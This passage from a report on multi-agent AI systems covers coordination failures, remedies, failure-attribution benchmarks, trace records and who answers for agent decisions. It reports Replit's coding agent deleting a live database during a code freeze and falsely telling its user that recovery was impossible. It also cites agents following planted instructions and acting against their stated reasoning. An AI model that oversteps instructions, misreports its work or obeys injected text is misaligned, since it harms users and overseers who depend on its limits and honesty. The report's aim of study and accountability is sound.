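Small models are particularly prone to this problem. *MASLab* (2025) ran the AgentVerse framework with a 14-billion-parameter model and found that formatting errors caused more than half of its failures on two benchmarks. *MASLab* chose this example because AgentVerse's scores were unusually low, so the result doesn't represent teams in general.

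### Better models or better organisation?

Better models should reduce failures of basic skill, such as unreadable messages. In the computing-budget test, the choice of model also affected how agents treated other users' jobs. Opus 5 teams finished work worth two and a half times as much as that of Sonnet 5 teams.

But the coordinator improved as well, so the team remained far behind it, by 20 points for Sonnet 5 and 34 for Opus 5. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend either. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model will behave well in a team because it behaves well alone, or that success in one team job will carry over to another.

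Stronger models may coordinate worse when they can't communicate. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random, with a probability matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it 26% or 31% of the time. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reasoned in similar ways from the same history and so made the same choice. The comparison didn't control for every difference between the runs, and several of the models are old.

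Changing how the work is organised can make a large difference, even with the same model. Jha and colleagues had an ordinary program keep track of the investigation while the model judged one component at a time. A score based on getting the diagnosis right in most repeated runs rose sevenfold on average. They redesigned a single agent's harness, but a team's orchestrator could divide the work the same way.

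Changing how agents are organised doesn't always have a measurable effect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 prediction-market questions, using the same model, tools and prompt template. They found no statistically significant difference between any two arrangements after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

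The evidence suggests that failures caused by unassigned work or late information are due more to how the team is organised than to how capable its models are. A stronger model can't act on a message it hasn't received, and it may follow a narrow assignment just as closely as a weaker one.

### Which remedies work?

The next table compares remedies that researchers have tested. The effects use different measures, so their sizes can't be ranked directly.

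| Remedy | Test | Measured effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer roles | ChatDev writing programs | Success up 9.4 points | Cemri and colleagues |
| Explicit roles | Debates | No detectable effect | Pitre and colleagues |
| Check against the overall goal | ChatDev writing programs | Success up 15.6 points | Cemri and colleagues |
| Review of each agent's part | Sepsis program | No reliable improvement | Srinivasan and colleagues |
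| Group chat | Sepsis program | Up 12.5 points, not significant | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Written safety specification | Sepsis program | Up 15.2 points | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Named safety lead | Sepsis program | Up 26.4 points | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Safety lead and specification | Sepsis program | Up 31.8 points | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on all information | Clinic | Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, Sonnet 5 from 65.3% to 91.8% | Paliskara and colleagues |
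| Only a lead may place the order | Failed group orders, run again | Opus 5 47.4% (45.5% without the remedy), Sonnet 5 29.4% (30.3%) | Paliskara and colleagues |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | Failed group orders, run again | Opus 5 73.1% (45.5%), Sonnet 5 62.3% (30.3%) | Paliskara and colleagues |

Naming a lead helps when nobody is responsible for the whole job. On the sepsis task, the safety lead was one of the eight coders and could change any part of the program. On its own, this remedy had uneven results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The written specification worked differently. It seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it didn't make them test the program more often. This difference may be why combining the two was the most reliable remedy. On the news task, the combination brought every model close to its single-agent score except Opus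 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

A lead also helped the researchers who shared a computing budget. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen didn't. In the group orders, a lead made almost no difference because it could still place the order before reading the request. A simple rule in the ordering software fixed much of this.

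How well independent verification works depends on what the checker examines. ChatDev improved when an agent compared the finished program with the user's goal. On the sepsis task, reviewers who approved one coder's work at a time didn't reliably help, even when instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The ChatDev result is encouraging, but the gain of 15.6 points amounts to only five more successful programs out of 32. The gain from clearer roles was three programs.

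The clinic instructions had some of the largest effects, but the researchers wrote them for failures they had already seen in that setting. A deployer would first need to read traces to find its own agent team's failures.

Leads and shared instructions also require someone with authority over all the agents, and there may be no such person when the agents belong to different companies. The owner of the platform they share can still enforce a rule, such as blocking an order until the agent placing it has read its messages.

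## Can anyone tell which agent or step caused a failure?

No one can reliably tell which agent or step caused a failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on traces of failed runs. The best models identified the step that caused the failure in about half of the short runs and two fifths of the long ones. Rerunning the job with one step corrected gives better evidence than reading the trace, but randomness, software changes and missing records can make a rerun misleading.

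### Why a full record doesn't show the cause

The first visible problem in a trace may come long after the mistake that caused it. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in early 2024. At step 2, a web-browsing agent downloaded a file with the wrong date. The error became apparent only at step 11, and the team named the wrong region. When three models analyzed the trace, one attributed the failure to a code error at step 6, and another suggested that this error might have a deeper cause. Only the third, the researchers' own model, identified step 2.

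Many failures produce no error message. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 example multi-agent systems and found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system finished normally but gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Crashes and timeouts made up about 8%.

A failed run can also contain several mistakes. Some may be harmless, while others do damage only because a later agent doesn't catch them.

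### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let S be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let τ(t) be the run that results from correcting step t, keeping everything before it and letting everything after it happen again. The decisive step of a failed run is then

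t* = the smallest t for which S(τ(t)) = 1

The agent that acted at step t* is the responsible agent.

Suppose a shop has three agents that handle refunds. A customer who bought a steel bottle and a glass bottle in separate orders asks to return the steel one.

| Step | Agent | Action | Result of correcting this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records | Passes on the order number of the glass bottle | Right refund |
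| 2 | Policy | Confirms that this order is recent enough to return | No error to correct |
| 3 | Payments | Refunds the order without comparing it with the customer's message | Right refund |
| 4 | Records | Tells the customer that the refund is complete | Wrong refund, because the money has already gone |

The policy agent receives only the order's number and date, so it has made no mistake. Steps 1 and 3 both qualify, and the definition selects step 1 because it came first.

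Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and that step isn't always the best one to fix. Fixing step 3 might help the shop more, since a comparison before payment would catch wrong order numbers whatever their source. *DeFA* (2026) instead has a model compare the qualifying steps and pick the one that most directly explains the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, so a single label is too narrow.

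Sometimes no step meets the definition. Suppose the payments agent can't see the customer's message and also sends the money to the wrong card. Correcting only step 1 still leaves the wrong card, and correcting only step 3 still leaves the wrong order. The run has two serious errors but no decisive step, and an investigator would have to correct both steps together to discover this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps.

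### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators labelled the responsible agent and decisive step in each. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and average about 29 steps.

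In the paper's tests, the best prompting method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method did best at naming the step, at 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because each agent may act many times, so a model that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent. The labels are also uncertain because the annotators sometimes disagreed.

### Do newer methods do better?

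Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained AgenTracer, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B, to name the agent and step that caused a failure from the trace alone. They trained it on more than 2,000 runs labelled by two methods. Counterfactual replay starts from a failed run. A model that has the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the system tries the next step, and it labels the first step where a correction makes the run succeed. Fault injection starts from a successful run. The system corrupts one step and reruns the rest, and if the run now fails, it labels that step as the cause.

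*Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes only the prompt. Its method, A2P, has a model explain why an agent took a suspicious action, propose a correction, and predict whether the next three to five turns would then lead to success. A2P doesn't rerun the agents, so it takes only about 25% more time and tokens than a plain prompt.

The table shows the percentage of runs for which each method named the right step. Scores are comparable only within a study, because the studies used different models and, judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only about half of the runs. The AgenTracer study's scores are for models that weren't given the right answer to the task.

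| Study | Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| | AgenTracer | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, plain prompt | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| Weng and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, plain prompt | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| | gpt-oss-120b, A2P | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| | Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 50.8 | 35.7 |
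| | GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 52.4 | 35.7 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at least sixfold, but only to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4. On the longer runs, the trained model, AgenTracer, correctly diagnosed only one more run out of 58 than Sonnet 4 did. Even so, its diagnoses seem useful. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave them to other agent systems as feedback over three rounds, performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%. A general self-criticism method lowered one system's accuracy by 5.5%.

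A2P nearly tripled accuracy on shorter runs and more than doubled it on longer ones, using the same model. However, an AI system did about 95% of the work for the study, including the experiments and the writing, and the human researchers advise readers to be cautious.

The recent models in Zheng and colleagues' test scored well without any special method, and nobody has established whether A2P would improve their scores further. Their ranking on longer runs means little, because a single run changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points. The models were better at naming the agent that caused a failure than the step. Opus 5 named the correct agent in 67% of shorter runs and 82% of longer ones.

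Zheng and colleagues also found signs that small models hold more information than appears in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 7B Qwen model, and it found the right step in 47.6% of shorter runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. This comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and may have learned where mistakes usually occur in that benchmark.

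Fault injection may produce better tests because researchers know where they put the error. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs made this way and, according to *ReCast* (2026), includes only errors that turned a successful run into a failed one. Injected errors could still be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### Naming the type of failure

Other researchers try to identify the type of failure instead of its location. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, had models sort failures into the 14 modes of the MAST taxonomy. They told the models which agents exchange messages with each other and what usually goes wrong in such an arrangement. They measured success with macro-F1, which is the average of the scores for each failure mode. Each score penalises both missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

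The extra information raised a small GPT model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 and GPT-5.4's from 0.372 to 0.399. These scores aren't comparable to Who&When percentages, because the models didn't have to name an agent or step. Each of the three frameworks in the main test used only one arrangement, so the extra information may have helped by describing that framework's usual faults. On a second set of runs with injected faults, the small model gained much less, from 0.304 to 0.321.

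Models can also classify the same failure differently. Ma and colleagues gave three models identical final answers, correct answers and definitions. The models often agreed on whether a run had failed but not on how it had failed. In one run, the system replied that its tools couldn't find the information, which one model classed as an empty answer and another as a factual error. Ma and colleagues give examples and a chart but no agreement statistic, and they didn't test whether the models would disagree about which agent or step was responsible.

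One response is to derive the categories from a system's own traces, as Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) do in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*.

### What makes a rerun misleading

To test a suspect step, the harness restores the recorded run up to that point, inserts the correction and lets the models and tools continue. The harness can reproduce the recorded steps exactly, but everything after the correction is a new run, which may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the correction.

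Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, and rounding differences on busy servers add more variation. Ma and colleagues found that repeated runs of a system involved mostly the same exchanges between agents, with an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1. The order of those exchanges varied more, with a similarity of 0.65.

A rerun can therefore succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If 20% of reruns succeed whatever happens at a certain step, then with five replacements that harmless step has a 67% chance of being counted as responsible. AgenTracer's replay method tries one correction per step, starting with the first step, and stops at the first success, so lucky reruns shift its labels towards early steps.

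It is safer to rerun the job many times with and without the correction and compare the success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* takes a similar approach, regenerating a step repeatedly and measuring how the outcomes shift. Smaller effects take more reruns to detect. If a correction raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, an investigator needs about 80 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

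If the provider has updated the model or harness since the failure, a rerun may succeed because of the update rather than the correction. *CARE* (2026), which describes a way to improve customer-service agents in production, varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately where possible. If the cause still isn't clear, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". If the provider has withdrawn the old model, nobody can repeat the original conditions.

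The data may have changed too. After a wrong refund, the order database no longer matches what the agents saw, so the investigator needs a copy made before the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a retry may succeed because of changes made between attempts, or fail because an earlier attempt left damage.

Missing logs can make a useful rerun impossible. If the trace leaves out tool results, an investigator can't restore the run or tell whether the records agent misread the database or got the wrong order from it. More complete logs also help models that only read traces. Zheng and colleagues cite TraceElephant, a 2026 benchmark in which access to full execution traces substantially improved attribution.

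### A cause is not the same as a fault

A causal finding identifies a component whose correction would have prevented the failure. This helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it doesn't establish who was at fault. Fault also depends on what each party knew and was supposed to do.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a planning agent that chooses an outdated software interface. A coding agent follows the plan faithfully, and a checking agent then reports that the program doesn't work with the rest of the system. The planner is the first suspect, but only if it had access to the current interface and no later check was responsible for catching outdated ones. A rerun with the right interface might succeed whether or not those two conditions hold, so it can't show whether they do.

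The same problem arises in the refund example. Suppose another company supplies the payments agent, and the shop never asked for the agent to check the order against the customer's message. Adding that check may be the best repair, even though the supplier did everything it agreed to do. Or suppose the records agent chose the wrong order because an employee had changed how the search tool sorts its results. A rerun would still trace the failure to step 1, but the employee or whoever approved the change might be at fault.

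The cause may also lie outside the agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests diagnosis on 275 controlled runs, most with injected faults such as slow tools and corrupted results. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang point out that a coding agent can fail a benchmark task because the instructions are ambiguous or the test itself is faulty.

### What a trace must contain

*CARE* collects the complete run, including tool results. It also collects the instructions and tool definitions in use, recent changes to them, and the version of any model that judged the result. Ma and colleagues would add details that monitoring tools usually omit, such as what triggered each retry and why an agent failed. To judge fault, an investigator also needs to know what each agent could see and who was responsible for each check. The table lists these records and others that the refund example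 requires.

| Record | Use in finding the cause | Use in judging fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, tool call and full tool result, with its time, agent and preceding step | Restores the run up to any step | Shows what each agent did |
| The exact text each model received | Allows a rerun from the same starting point | Shows what information each agent had |
| Versions and settings of models, harness, prompts and tools | Separates the effect of a correction from that of an update | Shows who changed what, and when |
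| A copy of the relevant data from before the run | Lets tools return the same results | Shows whether the data was already wrong |
| Errors, retries and timeouts, with reasons | Reveals problems that the final answer hides | Shows whether anyone received a warning |
| The final state and the method of checking it | Confirms that the run really failed | Shows what harm occurred |
| The owner of each agent, tool and check, and the rules in force | Identifies who can make the repair | Shows whose job it was to prevent the error |
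| Each human approval, and what the approver saw | Shows where a person changed the run | Shows what the approver could have known |

A deployer has to set up this recording before anything goes wrong, because it can't recover most of these details afterwards. Ma and colleagues warn, however, that detailed monitoring can slow a system down. Customer service traces also contain personal data, which limits who may read them. Agents' own explanations aren't always reliable, since the MAST researchers found many cases in which an agent's actions didn't match its stated reasoning.

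## Why is it unclear who answers for an agent's decision?

It is often unclear who answers for an agent's decision because several companies and people shape the decision but none of them makes it. The agent can't answer for it either, since it can't pay compensation and has nothing to lose. When a decision causes harm, someone could usually have prevented it, but the people and companies involved hadn't settled beforehand whose job that was.

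### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who has to explain it to the people it hurt, or who has to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to pay. A company can explain what went wrong or pay compensation without doing the other.

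Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, separates these questions with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. He caused the death but doesn't deserve blame for it. Kiener argues that he still owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and couldn't have stopped in time. It would be callous to tell them that the accident had nothing to do with him.

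Kiener's rule is that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not they were at fault. Most philosophers don't accept this. On a more common view, people answer only for what reflects their own judgment, and the driver's judgment was sound. Kiener admits that the argument for the rule isn't conclusive.

### One wrong refund, five parties

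Suppose a customer named Mei Davis returns a $300 coffee machine to a shop that has another customer with the same name. The shop's look-up tool used to show one customer per search, but its supplier has changed it to list every match, with the most recent first. The agent takes the first result and proposes a refund to the wrong Mei Davis. An employee checks the name, amount and return date shown on the request, which all look right, and approves it.

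| Party | What it controlled | What it could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training | That the model would sometimes pick the wrong customer, but not when |
| Harness vendor | What the approval screen shows | That a screen without a customer number can hide a mistaken identity |
| Tool provider | The search results, and any notice of the change | That a new result format could mislead software that relied on the old one |
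| Deployer (the shop) | The choice of components, the agent's permissions and the staffing | That some refunds would go wrong, and roughly how often if it had run tests |
| Supervising employee | A yes or no on each request | That some requests would be wrong, but not which |

All five contributed to the wrong refund, because any of them could have prevented it by choosing differently. How much blame each deserves depends on details that the table leaves out. For example, the tool provider deserves much of the blame if it gave no notice of its change, but the shop does if the provider warned it a month earlier and nobody there read the message.

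The customer will expect an explanation from the shop, the only one of the five she has dealt with. The shop may be unable to explain the decision without records from its suppliers. Who finally pays depends on contracts and the law.

The shop had the most control, since it chose the other components and decided what the agent could do without asking for approval. It had even more control if it wrote its own harness, as most teams interviewed in the builder survey did.

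### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can justly be blamed for what some machines do. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

For ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes.

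No manual can describe behaviour that a machine learns after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. No operator gave that command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the software had changed its own settings since the sale. A system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so the delay isn't a defect. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

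Unlike the lift, a refund agent uses a model whose weights normally stay fixed while it works. Some agents do store lessons from one run for use in the next, but most of an agent's unpredictability comes from randomness in its choice of tokens, requests that nobody anticipated, and changes made by its suppliers. The argument still applies, because it requires only that nobody could have predicted the harmful act.

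People may not need to be able to predict a particular act to be responsible for it. The shop can't tell which refund will go wrong, but if tests show an error rate of 1% and it handles 3,000 requests a day, it can expect about 30 wrong decisions daily. Matthias rejects this kind of knowledge in a footnote because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. By contrast, Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people who run large organisations need not have foreseen a subordinate's specific mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable.

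Thompson's standard is closer to how people judge risk elsewhere. A restaurant that stores meat badly isn't excused because it couldn't know which customer would fall ill. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning of their dangers. This makes the responsibility gap much narrower, because the gap then covers the single harmful act but not the decision to put the machine to use.

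A gap in responsibility remains when an agent causes harm even though its deployer tested it and limited what it could do. There may be nobody to blame, but this also happens without learning machines. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, a loss that society absorbs. Someone can still explain such a loss and pay for it.

Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a responsibility gap. Tigard describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies, whereas Matthias treats it as a fixed set of conditions that a new machine may fail to meet.

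Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed, and all had a duty to guard against accidents. By the same reasoning, all five parties owe Mei Davis an answer. This doesn't help her much if each refers her to the next, and Kiener accepts that having so many responsible parties is hard to deal with in practice.

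### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described that practical difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson objects that both distort responsibility, and would instead judge individuals by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion.

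Thompson rejects most of the standard excuses officials give under both tests. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse everyone who could have taken that person's place, and nobody would be responsible. So the employee who approved the refund can't excuse it by saying a colleague would have approved it too.

Ignorance excuses people only if it wasn't deliberate or negligent. The tool provider can't claim it didn't know that agents used its search tool if it sells the tool to shops that run agents. People who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were unpleasant. Competition may have pushed the shop into using an agent, but the shop could still have set a lower limit on refunds.

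In 1996, Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and added three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Agents invite the same excuses. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected that argument.

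Thompson admits that even after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. In the refund example, the supplier sent a vague notice, a designer left one field off a screen and a manager postponed a test. Each lapse is forgivable, but if together they cause a thousand refunds to go to the wrong people, no one person's fault is proportionate to the loss.

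### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage, and found that responsibility could also fall on a person who had limited control over the system's behaviour. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to the ethnography organisation EPIC's summary, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

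The employee in the refund example is badly exposed to blame. Their approval is the last human action in the trace, with a name and time attached, so an investigator working backwards will reach it first. The tool provider's change happened weeks earlier and may not appear in the trace.

The concept doesn't excuse every supervisor. The employee would deserve some blame if the screen had shown that the two customers lived at different addresses, and the employee had two minutes for each request but approved them all unread. According to Li and colleagues, people who sign off on a system's work need the evidence, the time and the power to act. In this case, the employee lacked the evidence and probably the time.

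A company that adds a supervisor to an unreliable agent may gain someone to blame without making the agent any safer. Matthias considers a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Having an expert confirm each diagnosis would solve the problem of responsibility, but the system exists because no expert is available. A less qualified person could approve the results and take the blame for errors, but the diagnoses would be no safer.

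### Which problems come from the agent itself?

Only the responsibility gap depends on the agent being unpredictable. Suppose the shop replaced its agent with a simple program that always picks the first search result. Anyone could predict its behaviour from the code and the tool's documentation, so there would be no responsibility gap. But the wrong Mei Davis would still get the money, several companies would still have contributed, and the employee would still be the easiest person to blame.

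More predictable models would therefore leave the problem of many hands and the moral crumple zone largely unchanged. A company that built its own model, harness and tools would have no suppliers to argue with, but its agent would be as unpredictable as before. Many of its employees might still share the responsibility.

These problems make each other worse. *Find the Gap* argues that machines can't bear moral responsibility, while the people involved rarely have to answer to those who may be harmed, because large organisations divide up the work. Companies also add supervisors because agents are unpredictable, and each supervisor is another person who can be blamed for a decision they barely influenced.

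### Two incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, investor Jason Lemkin, had authorised the agent to build an application and had then told it to make no more changes. He hadn't authorised the deletion, but Replit's system allowed it because the freeze was only an instruction in the agent's prompt and the agent still had permission to change the live database.

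Lemkin publicly blamed the agent and Replit. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and promised him a refund. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

This incident is weak evidence for a responsibility gap. A company that gives an agent write access to live data can expect it to damage some eventually, even if nobody could have predicted that the agent would delete the database on that day. Replit also found a remedy within days, so it had the control that Matthias argues is missing. Lemkin, the person working most closely with the agent, didn't become a crumple zone and take the blame, perhaps because he had a large audience and had published his instructions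 to the agent.

The second case is Anthropic's Claude Code, which got worse in March and April 2026 because of three changes. Anthropic had authorised two of them, and the third was a bug that nobody had authorised. Users had approved none of the three. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that its changes were the cause, undid them and promised more cautious releases.

A company that relied on Claude Code in those weeks had to answer to its customers for any bad code it delivered. It could not have explained the decline, because Anthropic gave its account only after undoing the last of the three changes. The deployer could have become a crumple zone because it was closer to the harm than the supplier that had caused it.

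In both incidents, one company controlled the faulty part and admitted the fault, which made responsibility unusually easy to assign. Disputes between several suppliers are less likely to become public, so these cases probably make the problem of many hands look smaller than it is.

### Naming an owner and recording who did what

Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong, which he calls design responsibility. He argues that an organisation should name people to monitor how it works and, when they find a weakness, to make or recommend changes. If they ignore a weakness and it leads to a disaster, it is clear whom to hold responsible, even if many others contributed. He notes the irony that this solves the problem of many hands by adding more people.

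He adds that these overseers must be independent and well informed, and that the two requirements conflict. For the refund agent, the head of customer service would know the work well but might have a bonus that depends on fast refunds. An outside auditor would have no stake in fast refunds but might not know that the look-up tool had changed. Whoever owns the agent also needs the power to stop it, or they too will be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

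Inquiries often avoid naming who was responsible. Thompson's example is the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose report deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson considers this politically understandable but harmful, because officials can't learn what they should have done differently. Naming an owner in advance makes the choice to name someone afterwards less political.

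Giving agents their own identities makes records fairer. If a refund agent uses an employee's login, the payment system will record that the employee issued the refund. The log then creates a moral crumple zone by attributing the agent's action to a person. If the agent has its own identity, linked to the person or team that authorised it, the log records both. This prevents a common mistake about who acted, though it doesn't establish who was at fault.

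In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, authorise their actions and keep reliable records of them, using existing identity standards where possible. The paper is a project proposal published for comment, so it sets no requirements.

Incident reporting also makes it harder to plead ignorance. Under Thompson's test, ignorance is no excuse for a kind of mistake that a competent person should anticipate, and each published incident adds to what competent people should know. Now that Replit's agent has deleted live data during a freeze, a vendor whose agent does the same can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

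### Limiting what an agent may do

Narrow permissions reduce the harm that anyone has to answer for, even when the agent misreads or ignores its instructions, as the Replit agent did. They also help when outsiders plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. For example, an agent that can't send money to a new card won't do so even if it follows a planted instruction to try. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 1,054 cases in which an agent based on GPT-4, an old model, followed planted instructions about a quarter of the time.

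A permission can also require human approval for certain actions. Suppose the shop asks an employee to approve every refund above $200, and these make up 5% of its 3,000 daily requests. At one minute each, the employee needs two and a half hours a day, compared with 50 hours to review everything. If 1% of decisions are wrong and errors are equally common at all amounts, the employee will see only one or two of the 30 daily errors. The rest go through, so the rule does little to reduce the number of losses, but it limits each of these to $200 and their daily total to less than $5,700.

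This partly answers Matthias's objection that a machine with a human checker isn't worth having. The shop still saves most of the labour, and a person checks the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage. A person should also check irreversible actions, even when the sums are small.

### What the governance frameworks add

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) complained that few governance frameworks made clear who is responsible for an agent's actions, how to audit its decisions or when people should intervene. Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that addresses all three. It asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It recommends dividing duties clearly among developers, deployers and users, limiting the tools and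 data each agent can use, and requiring approval for important steps such as irreversible actions.

The framework is voluntary, so an organization can adopt the parts that cost little and skip the rest. Such advice is also largely untested. Syed and colleagues propose a similar set of checks for six phases of an agent's life, from specification to monitoring, and acknowledge that nobody has validated it in practice.

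A deployer can adopt most of these measures on its own only while it controls every agent involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. The examples in the table apply these settings to the shop.

| Setting | Example | Who can set the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The shop runs every agent that handles a refund | The shop |
| Federated governance | The shop's agent deals with a courier's agent on a marketplace | The organisations together, under agreed rules |
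| Open environment | A customer's own agent contacts the shop over the internet | No central authority |

In the first setting, the shop can name an owner, give each agent an identity and withdraw its permissions. In the second, it can do this only for its own agent. If the courier's agent wrongly confirms that a parcel has come back, the shop can't inspect that agent or switch it off, and the two companies may have different interests in finding out what happened. The marketplace rules would have to specify in advance who keeps the records and who must explain a failure.

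In the third setting, the shop may not know who runs the other agent. Reid and colleagues conclude that at each stage, fewer controls are within the deployer's reach and more depend on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. For some risks, no existing organisation can act. They assume that people follow the rules they have agreed to, so their analysis doesn't cover a manager who raises the refund limit to clear a backlog.

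### Does human approval catch errors?

Approval helps only if people notice what is wrong, and the evidence suggests that they often don't. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist, even though authors, reviewers and editors had all had a chance to notice. The Australian government published a report it had received from the consulting firm Deloitte that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

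These figures show that errors get past reviewers, but not what share of errors reviewers catch. They also help explain why careful reviewers miss errors. An invented reference looks like a real one, so a reviewer has to search for the cited work to tell the difference. The employee who approved the refund to the wrong Mei Davis had the same problem, because nothing on the screen was false. Showing a customer number and a link to the original order would have helped more than telling the employee to be careful.

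People also tend to trust a machine's advice, a habit called automation bias. In a 2012 review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that wrong advice from medical software raised clinicians' risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The effect could be larger or smaller for an employee who approves an agent's requests, because the employee starts from a finished proposal, while the clinicians made their own decisions with the software's help.

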